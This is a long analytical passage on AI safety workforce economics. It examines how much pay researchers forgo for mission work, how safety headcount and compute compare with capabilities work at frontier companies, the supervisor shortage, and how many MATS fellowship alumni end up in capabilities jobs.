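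*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) tested whether workers accept less pay from an employer with a social purpose. The first experiment used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for very small online jobs. Burbano asked 434 workers for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting an image. She then picked a payment at random, and only workers who had said they would accept that amount could do the job, so they had no reason to overstate their minimum. The average minimum was 14.0 cents among workers who had read a message about the employer's gifts to charity and 15.8 cents among those who had not, an 11% difference that was only marginally significant. The difference was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and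 the message reduced that gap by about 6 cents.

In the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a freelancing site. The 79 applicants bid for jobs worth around $100. Those who read that the company aimed to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. A few very high bids account for part of this gap. When Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for differences between the applicants, the message lowered bids by about $33. The message also promised excellent customer service, so social purpose may not explain the whole effect.

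The discounts of 11% and 44% can't be scaled up to estimate $m$. On $350,000, Kidd's figure for a junior engineer at a frontier company, they would come to $38,500 and $154,000, and someone who forgoes two cents on a minute's work may be much less willing to forgo sums that large. The workers may also have had reasons other than principle for accepting less. In the first experiment, those who took the charity programme as a sign that the employer treats its workers well asked for less, while those who said it made them feel good did not clearly do so once Burbano accounted for their other beliefs. Mechanical Turk workers do small jobs for strangers, so it makes sense for them to accept a little less from someone who seems likely to pay.

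Both of Burbano's employers presented themselves as ordinary businesses, and workers did the same task whether or not they saw the message. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a frontier company gains by describing its mission than of what a safety nonprofit gains by having one. For instance, if the mission language in Anthropic's pretraining posting persuades a safety researcher that the job serves the same purpose as her current work, her $m$ falls, and a smaller raise is enough to move her. If she believes that a careful company has to be at the front of the field, her $m$ could even be negative, in which case she would take the capabilities job at equal pay.

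### The academics who moved to industry

AI academics are the closest precedent, because technology companies have spent two decades hiring them away from jobs that offered less money but more freedom. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publications to US Census records of jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. The top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, reports that 68% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2019, up from 48% in 2001.

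The share outside industry fell from 52% to 32% as the pay gap at the top widened enormously. This roughly matches Roy's model, in which some people leave at each increase and a sizeable group stays. But the $1.5 million applies only to the top 1%, while the shares cover everyone, and much else changed over the same years. Offers have also kept rising since 2019. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reported that new AI PhDs were commanding high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries.

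Much of the movement from academia to industry happened at the start of careers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer science researchers and found a large shift towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Among those with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47%. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top firm more strongly than a move to academia. Counting professors who resigned would have missed most of these people, and counting safety researchers who resign similarly misses people who choose capabilities work over safety work at the start of their careers.

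It is harder to say how much of this was due to pay. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used the affiliations on about 786,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 to work out when researchers changed employers. Among researchers whose careers they could observe for at least five years, about 10% moved to industry at some point, and the net flow from academia to industry grew. Researchers whose papers had more influence were more likely to move in a given year, as were those in deep learning, the use of large neural networks. Higher offers could explain either pattern, but deep learning researchers may also have moved for data and computing power that few universities can afford. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data, so they could not separate the two explanations.

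Some of the academics may have had no academic job to choose. Inside Higher Ed describes a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, which says that AI experts were still interested in academic careers, but universities had not hired enough AI faculty to keep up with student demand. The report argues that the best-known stories, which are about money, mislead. In one such story, Uber hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre in 2015 with doubled salaries and bonuses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the model, someone with a very high $m$ still goes to industry if nobody offers her an academic job.

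*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that after AI professors left universities between 2004 and 2018, students at those universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the professors who left had tenure, worked at top universities or specialised in deep learning. *The AI brain drain*, Simon Business School's account of an early draft, reports that the effect was greatest for doctoral students and for students who arrived after the professor had left. Start-ups are a poor proxy for safety research, but the same mechanism could apply. If a high salary draws away a senior safety researcher, the field could also lose work by the people that researcher would have trained.

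Academics' moves to industry are a useful precedent because some of the employers are the same, the skills overlap, and academics also gave up something they valued. But an academic who moved to Google could often continue the same research and publish it. Google accounted for 167 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, in 2019, more than twice as many as Stanford. A safety researcher who moves to a pretraining team has to stop doing safety research, and may believe that the new job makes a catastrophe more likely. Few academics had such an objection to moving, so an equal pay gap should move fewer safety researchers to capabilities teams than it moved academics to industry. The precedent is a better guide to moves from safety nonprofits to company safety teams, where people also change employers but keep their subject.

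However, safety nonprofits offer nothing comparable to tenure, so their staff give up less job security by leaving than a tenured professor does.

### Low pay as a filter for commitment

If people with a high $m$ accept lower pay, an employer can use low pay to select for them. The MATS fellowship has done this deliberately. In 2023 MATS responded to critics who feared that such programmes train people who then go into capabilities work. It said its grants were "significantly less" than what the typical participant could get from an industry internship, though well above comparable academic pay. It also required applicants to have background knowledge of AI safety and to engage seriously with the subject in their applications.

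MATS then reduced its stipend for the winter of 2023–24. For autumn 2026, it offered a stipend of $5,000 a month for ten weeks (about $11,500 in total), plus housing, meals, travel and a separate computing budget.

Low pay also excludes able people who have dependants or debts. Suppose two applicants to a ten-week safety fellowship with a stipend of $11,500 could each earn $30,000 in an industry internship instead. The first has no debts and would give up $20,000 to work on safety, so he accepts the fellowship. The second would give up $40,000, but she has no savings and owes $6,000 a month in rent, childcare and loan payments. That comes to about $13,800 over the ten weeks, which is more than the stipend, so she has to decline. Free housing near the programme doesn't help her much, because she still has to pay for her family's home. The fellowship therefore gets the less committed applicant.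 Low pay also does little to test the commitment of an applicant with rich parents, for whom $20,000 is a small sacrifice.

Whether low pay is worth using as a filter depends on how much harm it does to turn away a committed researcher, compared with admitting an uncommitted one. MATS estimated in 2023 that one more typical participant working on safety does enough good to offset the harm from 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, since most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation. If so, a filter that turns away one committed researcher has to keep out at least five future capabilities researchers to break even, which favors a loose filter. The case for a loose filter is weaker when places are scarce, because if a committed researcher can't afford to take a place, the next applicant gets it and only the difference between the two is lost. An uncommitted applicant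 who gets in also takes a place from someone who would have used it for safety.

A ten-week pay cut also does little to deter the people it is meant to screen out. An engineer who sees the fellowship as a route to a frontier company can treat the $18,500 he forgoes as a small investment if it helps him get a job paying $350,000 a year. The requirement to know the subject and write about it seriously is probably harder for him to meet, and it disadvantages applicants with children only by taking up time. An extra allowance for dependants would make the pay cut less unfair without making the programme more attractive to him.

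Permanently low pay is a stronger test of commitment, because staff have to accept the sacrifice every year. For the same reason, it excludes more people, including those who could live on a small stipend for a summer but not on a small salary for a decade. METR has largely given up this filter by offering salaries close to those of frontier companies, though its staff still make a substantial sacrifice by forgoing equity.

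## Do companies give capabilities work more positions and resources than safety work?

Frontier companies devote far more people and computing power to building models than to making them safe. The size of the gap is uncertain because companies rarely publish figures by type of work, and outside estimates use different definitions of safety work.

### How many people do safety work

Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed count of the whole AI safety field. He estimated that about 400 people worked in it full time in 2022, 300 of them in technical research and the rest in areas such as policy and advocacy. His estimate for September 2025 was 1,100, including 600 in technical research. The number of technical researchers therefore doubled in three years, growing by about 25% a year. A curve McAleese fitted to every year since 2010 gives slightly slower growth, 21%.

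McAleese searched for safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each work on safety. The estimates contain errors in both directions. McAleese listed 10 technical safety staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. McAleese also listed 25 people at a Cambridge centre, where someone thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant. The method misses people who do safety research at organisations that don't call themselves safety organisations, so the total is probably too low.

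McAleese's count is least reliable for the frontier companies. It lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 that the company has about 200 people working on safety, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have expanded its safety staff thirteenfold in the eight months between the two counts. Kolter's figure includes people who build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave, and carry out investigations, whereas McAleese was looking for full-time research teams.

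In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, her total was about 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Subtracting roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, compared with McAleese's 70. Mentat objects that the column doesn't define a safety role, which could mean anything from alignment research to moderating what users do.

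The 3.4% is also a poor measure of the balance between safety and capabilities work, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. There seems to be no public count of research staff at these companies, but if, hypothetically, a fifth of the employees were researchers, including all 373 safety staff, safety would make up 17% of research staff.

Job openings suggest that research is a small part of the companies. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the openings listed in early March by type of job. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. They didn't separate safety research from capabilities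 research, and they warn that one posting can lead to ten hires or none.

Published research is an even weaker guide. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 378 publications from three companies. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, falling at Anthropic, and low at Google DeepMind. But commenters pointed out that the analysis left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that frontier companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. A company could therefore publish mostly safety research while doing mostly capabilities research.

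### Growing in number while shrinking as a share

Let $S$ be the number of safety staff and $C$ the number of capabilities staff, growing at yearly rates $g_S$ and $g_C$. After $n$ years the ratio between them is

$$\frac{S_n}{C_n} = \frac{S_0}{C_0}\left(\frac{1+g_S}{1+g_C}\right)^n$$

If the growth rate of safety staff, $g_S$, is above zero but below that of capabilities staff, $g_C$, the number of safety staff rises while their ratio to capabilities staff falls. For example, if safety staff grow 25% a year and capabilities staff 50%, the ratio halves in a little under four years, although the number of safety staff more than doubles.

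*Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026) discusses OpenAI's reported plan to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026. To keep the same share of the company, its safety staff would have to grow from 200 to nearly 400. If they grew only to 250, their share would fall from between 4% and 5% to about 3%. But many of the new jobs are in sales or in helping businesses use AI. Filling those jobs lowers safety's share of the workforce without adding anyone to capabilities work, so a falling share isn't enough to show that capabilities research is crowding out safety.

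Some safety teams are growing much faster than 25% a year. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and FAR AI was doubling. This is consistent with McAleese's figure for the whole field because other groups grow slowly or close, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did in 2024. A safety team that triples in a year also grows relative to capabilities teams, unless they grow just as fast.

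Even when a company's safety team grows faster than its capabilities staff, job seekers may still find far more openings in capabilities. Suppose the safety team grows from 30 to 90 people in a year while the capabilities staff grows from 600 to 900. The ratio of capabilities to safety staff falls from 20 to 1 to 10 to 1, but the company has added 300 capabilities jobs and only 60 safety jobs. Someone who would accept either kind of job still finds five times as many openings in capabilities.

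### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

Researchers also need computing power for many experiments on large models. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

That was less than 20% of all the computing OpenAI would have. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing a year by July 2023, and its total then doubled annually. Twenty units would be 20% of the total at the start, 10% a year later, and 2.5% after three years. The wording also didn't guarantee 20 units every year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the computing in the fourth.

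About half a dozen people familiar with the team all told Kahn, a journalist at Fortune, that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

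The New Yorker later investigated OpenAI for 18 months and put the team's share of computing at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That share could have been consistent with a promise to deliver most of the computing in the fourth year, but OpenAI dissolved the team, then about 25 people, after less than one year. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have said how much computing the teams that took over the work have received.

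It is less clear why the leaders refused. Five of Kahn's sources said access to computing got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over computing. If so, the shortage was partly the result of a personal feud. Another source said the problems had existed from the start, which fits better with the company putting its products first.

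The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. A safety researcher in that position has a reason to leave, or to join a team with more computing power, even if nobody offers a raise.

### What companies have disclosed since

Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to an estimate the company published in September 2026 and EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing, among other things, and says that outside evaluators will check Anthropic's numbers.

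This 6% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing the company had secured, including what it used to serve customers. If research and development took half of Anthropic's computing, safety would have had 3% of the total. The 6% also covers a single week, and the share could be quite different in a week with a large training run.

A low share of computing doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers lack the computing they need. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing than training frontier models, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. An experiment on whether a finished model lies can use a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. Comparing how often a company turns down computing requests from its safety teams and its capabilities teams would be a better way to detect scarcity. Kahn's sources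 described OpenAI refusing requests from safety researchers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published refusal rates for the two groups.

OpenAI has since given a 20% figure for a different kind of safety spending. In August 2026 it said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest AI work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, as *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add only 2% to the total. This pays for monitoring AI agents, not for safety researchers' own experiments.

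Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job by type and publish the totals. They warn that companies under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to exploit loopholes, though they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Their proposal also requires distinguishing capabilities research from other research, which is as difficult for computing jobs as it is for staff positions.

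A company can give safety research more computing without giving capabilities research less, because it can use computing that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can draw on either source. In one version of the model, a catastrophe has a 75% chance of happening if development goes at full speed. Moving computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

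### Money without supervisors

Outside the frontier companies, safety organisations are mostly short of supervisors. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. They described many talented juniors trying to enter the field and too few senior researchers to train them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start, even when they have the money to hire more staff.

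A nonprofit with five senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors has room for 15 juniors. Doubling its budget doesn't add places unless the money brings in another supervisor. Supervisors can take on more people, up to a point. Kidd had heard of one person on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18 direct reports. In a 40-hour week, that leaves a little over two hours for each of them, even if the manager does nothing else.

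Kidd said there are always jobs in AI safety for the best people, but hiring managers find it extremely hard to fill them because most applicants fall below the bar. Teichman found that the most persuasive evidence of a candidate's ability is having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. Newcomers can't easily get either without first getting into the field. Fellowships help by letting senior researchers watch them work for a few months, though some employers told Teichman that three months was too short to tell who could do research independently.

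An April 2026 estimate put the number of people completing AI safety research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. If the 600 technical jobs McAleese counted grew by 25%, that would create 150 new ones. The real gap between fellows and new jobs is smaller, because people leave existing jobs, some fellows return to university or do a second fellowship, and McAleese's count misses many positions. But the count would have to be far too low for everyone who wanted a safety job to find one.

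If companies give capabilities work more positions and resources, that could explain why people with safety training end up there without competitive hiring. A fellow who applies to ten safety organisations, gets no offers and then joins a pretraining team didn't turn down safety work for a higher salary. She may be an excellent engineer who isn't yet ready to run her own research, and a large capabilities team with people to train her might still hire her. Paying safety researchers more wouldn't have kept her in safety work, but another supervisor might have. To distinguish her case from one where a company lured someone away, we would need to know whether she had a safety offer when she accepted the capabilities job, which career profiles don't record.

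The interviews are good evidence that employers see a shortage of supervisors, but Teichman describes them as impressions rather than a quantitative study. The interviewees were also the people doing the hiring, and rejected applicants might put more blame on poor selection. MATS itself has an interest in concluding that better training programmes are needed.

The explanation fits frontier companies less well. Teichman found that some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people but couldn't because of internal headcount limits. If a company has supervisors and money but allows its safety team no new positions, the missing jobs result from its own priorities. Frontier companies also give their own engineers, who already know the code, many of the jobs that turn safety research into working products. This leaves fewer openings for fellows.

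Competition for senior researchers can also cause the shortage of junior jobs. If a capabilities team hires one of the nonprofit's five supervisors, the nonprofit has room for 12 juniors instead of 15. Three newcomers may then take capabilities jobs because they couldn't find safety jobs, even though nobody tried to recruit them away from safety work.

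## Where do people trained in safety research end up working?

Training programmes offer the best chance of finding out whether new researchers are diverted from safety into capabilities work, because programme staff know who came to learn safety research and can look up where those people work a few years later. MATS seems to have published more about where its alumni work than any other programme.

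### One respondent in 72

In early and mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the 72, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if its goals are bad. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. The other 15 or so respondents gave different answers. They probably include a postdoc who was researching other subjects and thinking about alignment in their spare time.

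MATS originally reported that 7% of surveyed alumni, or five people, were working in capabilities, and later corrected this to 1.4%. Two of the five had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered, and two more had first answered in September 2024, too late for the dataset. MATS calculated that adding the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but considered that misleading because several other alumni had also answered late. MATS is right not to add only the late answers from people in capabilities, but the other late answers would make little difference unless there were many of them. Adding ten, all from people outside capabilities, would make the share 3 out of 84, or 3.6%.

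The corrected report still quotes how those three people described their jobs. One was on the "Pretraining team at Anthropic", which is clearly capabilities work. Another wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which is a mix of both. The third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at a start-up incubator, which sounds more like safety work. MATS doesn't say which of the three answered in time to be counted in the 1.4%, so the figure could represent any of these jobs.

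Respondents classified their own work, as in the incubator case. When a reader asked where safety staff at frontier companies appeared in the results, MATS replied that they had generally chosen alignment or control, and that some had also chosen capabilities. Two people doing the same job, such as RLHF, could therefore have given different answers.

### The alumni who did not answer

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in total, and about 85 did not answer. Let $q$ be the share of those 85 who were working on capabilities. The share among all 157 is then

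$$p = \frac{1 + 85q}{157}$$

The survey gives no information about $q$, so here is what different values would imply:

| Share of silent alumni in capabilities ($q$) | Number of alumni in capabilities | Share of all alumni ($p$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 1.4% (same as respondents) | 2 | 1.4% |
| 5% | 5 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 6.1% |
| 20% | 18 | 11.5% |
| 100% | 86 | 55% |

Without any assumption about the alumni who didn't answer, the true share working on capabilities could be from 0.6% to 55%. The late answers bring the number known to have chosen capabilities to three, which raises the minimum to 3 out of 157, or 1.9%, if they were already in those jobs when the others answered. So 1.4% is probably too low, even if nobody else was working on capabilities. The same calculation puts the share doing alignment or control work, including independent researchers, between 36% and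 90%.

The top of the range isn't credible, since it would require every alumnus who didn't respond to have gone into capabilities. MATS says that its alumni's employers are usually public, so somebody would probably have noticed if half the alumni of its first four programmes had joined pretraining teams. But it's just as implausible that the alumni who didn't respond were just like those who did. Someone who has left safety work has less reason to fill in a form for a safety programme and may find the questions awkward. In the survey, 39% of respondents also said they would benefit from job recommendations, which an engineer with a good job at a frontier company doesn't need.

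The result could be quite different if alumni working on capabilities were less willing to answer. Suppose 10 of the 157 alumni were working on capabilities and only one of them answered, while 71 of the other 147 did. MATS would have received the same 72 answers it reported, with one person in capabilities, but the true share would be 6.4%. On the other hand, many of the alumni who didn't answer may have gone back to university or left AI, which would lower the share in safety without raising the share in capabilities.

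### From 1.4% to 8 to 1

Later figures from MATS show about the same share of alumni in safety, but give a less favourable picture of capabilities jobs. In a 2025 advertisement for its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme said that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni now worked in the field. The 80% seems to apply to a smaller group than the 446, because another announcement of the same programme limited it to people who graduated before 2025. Multiplying the two figures would therefore not give a reliable count of alumni in the field. MATS did not include a method or a breakdown of the other 20% in any of these advertisements.

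According to a 2026 forum comment, apparently by a MATS staff member because it refers to "our alumni", MATS's longitudinal career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. MATS doesn't seem to have published the data, so readers can't check which alumni the ratio covers or how their jobs were classified. In 2024, MATS said it was researching where each alumnus had ended up and would share the results, and the ratio may come from that work.

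At a ratio of 8 to 1, about 11% of people in either kind of job are in capabilities. If 80 of every 100 alumni work in safety, the same ratio puts 10 in capabilities and leaves 10 in neither, so the ratio is compatible with the 80%. For the first four programmes, 10% would be about 16 people, or four per programme. In 2023, MATS thought it "very unlikely" that it was producing even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort, which was too optimistic if the ratio holds for the early programmes.

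Much of the difference between 1.4% and 11% could come from definitions. The 1.4% is a share of all respondents, including those in neither kind of work, while the 11% leaves those people out. It also matters whether an independent researcher counts as having a safety role. The 2024 answers give quite different ratios depending on these choices:

| Way of counting | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio | Capabilities as a share of both |
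|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including independent researchers | 56 | 1 | 56 to 1 | 1.8% |
| Excluding independent researchers | 35 | 1 | 35 to 1 | 2.8% |
| Excluding independent researchers, adding the two late capabilities answers | 35 | 3 | 12 to 1 | 7.9% |
| 2026 comment | not given | not given | 8 to 1 | 11.1% |

The ratio of 12 to 1 is slightly unfair to MATS because it leaves out any late answers from people in safety. The apparent eightfold growth in the share working in capabilities, from 1.4% to 11%, mostly reflects different ways of counting a handful of people.

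Some alumni have probably moved since 2024 as well. The 21 independent researchers were the most likely to move, because independent research often depends on short grants. One alumnus, after years of applying for any safety position that suited their circumstances, told MATS that working on short-term grants was too stressful. If five of the 21 had since taken capabilities jobs and nobody else had moved, 51 respondents would now work in safety and 6 in capabilities, a ratio of 8.5 to 1. Moves by only about five people would therefore turn the most favourable count of the 2024 survey into roughly the 2026 ratio.

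Surveys soon after a programme miss these later moves. MATS followed up participants in a 2024 extension phase within about five months, when 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. But a third were doing independent research, and many of them would soon need another grant or a job. A count two or three years later would be a much better test of whether they stayed.

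Non-response could also explain part of the gap, if the 2026 ratio includes people who ignored the survey, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For 10% of alumni from the first four programmes to have been working on capabilities in 2024, about 17% of those who didn't answer would have had to be doing so, compared with 1.4% of those who did answer. That is possible, but it would be a large difference between two groups who had gone through the same fellowship.

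Later cohorts may also differ from earlier ones. A participant in the fourth and eighth programmes wrote that people strongly worried about existential risk were the exception in both. If that is true, and if such people became rarer as MATS grew, the results for early alumni will be too optimistic about later ones. One person's impression of two programmes can't establish either point, and MATS hasn't published the 8 to 1 ratio by cohort.

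MATS published some results by cohort from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. In the cohorts for which it gives a breakdown, about 95% of the 106 respondents were at an AI safety organisation and about 81% were at a frontier company, so at least three-quarters must have been in both categories. The categories describe employers, not teams, and an alumnus in pretraining at Anthropic could be counted the same way as one in alignment. The survey's written summary also gives a lower range for safety organisations, "50–80%+". MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The survey therefore doesn't help in deciding between 1.4% and 11%.

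### Frontier companies outside the safety teams

Outside MATS, the largest collection of career records comes from Christopher Clay, who reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. The other fellowships include GovAI, which trains people in AI governance, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. Clay estimated that around 30 people, or 4.5%, were working at frontier companies but not explicitly on the safety teams. The share still working in AI safety was very similar to MATS's 80%.

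Clay's approach avoids the surveys' main weakness, nonresponse, because it uses people's profiles instead of their replies to emails. But it is harder to tell from a profile what someone does. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and then judged by eye whether each person worked in safety, without a formal definition. He produced the estimates quickly and regards them as a rough guide.

Some of the 30 people outside the safety teams may not do capabilities work. The count would include a policy adviser at OpenAI or a security engineer at Anthropic, and it might include an alignment researcher whose profile says only "member of technical staff". But it excludes anyone doing capabilities work at a start-up or at a technology company that doesn't train frontier models, so a researcher who went from a fellowship to a company building AI coding tools would not be part of the 4.5%.

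The 4.5% is also an average that includes people who were never likely to become capabilities researchers. Few journalists or policy specialists could get a job in pretraining. If none of the 30 came from the four programmes that mainly train people for policy or journalism (GovAI, Talos, IAPS and Tarbell), they would be about 7% of the people from the remaining programmes. If all 30 came from MATS, they would be about 14% of its alumni in the dataset. Clay's estimate is therefore compatible with 8 to 1 for MATS, even though 4.5% is much lower than 11%. Publishing the 30 by fellowship and job title would resolve much of this uncertainty. Clay has offered to share the dataset with researchers who ask.

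Some of the 647 were still on a fellowship at the time, so they had not yet had a chance to leave. Others had gone from one fellowship to the next. Clay found that 11% of the fellows did another fellowship afterwards, although the figure for MATS was 7%. Junior positions are scarce, so some of these people may have been waiting for a safety job they never got. It would take another check a year or two later to tell whether they stayed in safety work.

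### What would they have done otherwise?

Even if 11% of MATS alumni do work on capabilities, it is unclear whether MATS increased or reduced the number of capabilities researchers, because none of these datasets includes a comparison group. If 25% of similar people who didn't attend went into capabilities, the fellowship may have kept 14 of every 100 participants out of that work. If only 3% did, it may have led 8 of every 100 into it, perhaps by improving their CVs.

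MATS argued in 2023 that most of its participants would have ended up working in AI anyway. The typical participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, which makes the claim more plausible. But many AI jobs contribute nothing to frontier models, so MATS could still have added capabilities researchers even if the claim is correct. For example, someone who would have spent a career on medical imaging might have joined MATS and then gone to work on pretraining at Anthropic.

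When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 cohort what they might have done that winter without the programme, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 21% said working at a technology company outside alignment, 13% said independent alignment research with a mentor, and 13% said taking classes. People could choose more than one answer. The responses suggest that a good number would have done safety research anyway, at least for a few months, while about a fifth might have worked at a technology company. The question didn't cover where they would have been three years later, which they may not have known.

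Participants can also be unsure whether the training had a good effect. One early participant told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without it, and put the chance that this was good at less than 70%.

A record of where people started would help a little. The organisers of an introductory alignment course, with a curriculum designed by Richard Ngo, made offers to 342 people and estimated from their applications that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. The organisers could then compare this with the number working on it later. But people who apply for an alignment course are already interested in the subject, and some would have found a safety job without the course. Clay hasn't solved this problem either, and has asked for ideas.

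### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

The obvious comparison group is people whom MATS almost accepted, since they applied for the same training and were probably interested in similar work. Kidd has put MATS's acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with safety research experience. Competition has since become much tougher. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS used a scoring system to choose about 600 for the final stage, where each research group ranked the applicants who had chosen it. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list.

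The study should compare the people who received the last offers with those at the top of the waiting list in the same research group. It should still count people as waitlisted if they later got a place. Otherwise it would move those who were keenest to attend into the offer group. Comparing people just above and just below the cut-off at 600 wouldn't work, because the research groups almost never ranked applicants from the bottom of the 600, so hardly anyone on either side of the cut-off took part.

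Applicants just above and below the admission cutoff were probably quite similar, because selection is imprecise. MATS found that information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. However, coding test scores predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them. Capabilities teams also want good programmers, so fellows might get more offers from those teams simply because they code better. The study would need to compare fellows and waitlisted applicants with similar coding scores.

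One cohort wouldn't be enough. Suppose the study followed 60 fellows and 60 waitlisted applicants, and found 11% of the fellows in capabilities, compared with 20% of the others. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{n} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{n}}$$

For $n = 60$, that is about 6.6 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 9 points. For $n = 300$, it is about 2.9 points, and a gap of 9 points would be hard to attribute to chance. MATS has application data for five cohorts, which might provide nearly enough people if each cohort had a waiting list of similar size. The most recent applicants would need a few years before their careers were worth comparing.

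Someone would then have to record every job each person took, with its team and starting date. Two people could classify each job as safety, capabilities, mixed or unknown, without knowing whether its holder had attended MATS. If a public profile was too vague, they could email the person and ask only which team they worked on, since more people would answer that than a long survey. The response rate matters because the range of possible results is as wide as the share of people whose jobs remain unknown. That range was 54 percentage points in the 2024 survey, and would be 5 if the study could classify 95% of the jobs.

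The dates of each job would distinguish two kinds of loss that a single snapshot combines. A fellow who goes straight to a pretraining team is diverted at entry, while one who spends two years on alignment before joining the same team switches from safety to capabilities. A snapshot in the third year would show both fellows working on capabilities. It would also fail to show that someone had worked on capabilities for a year before returning to safety.

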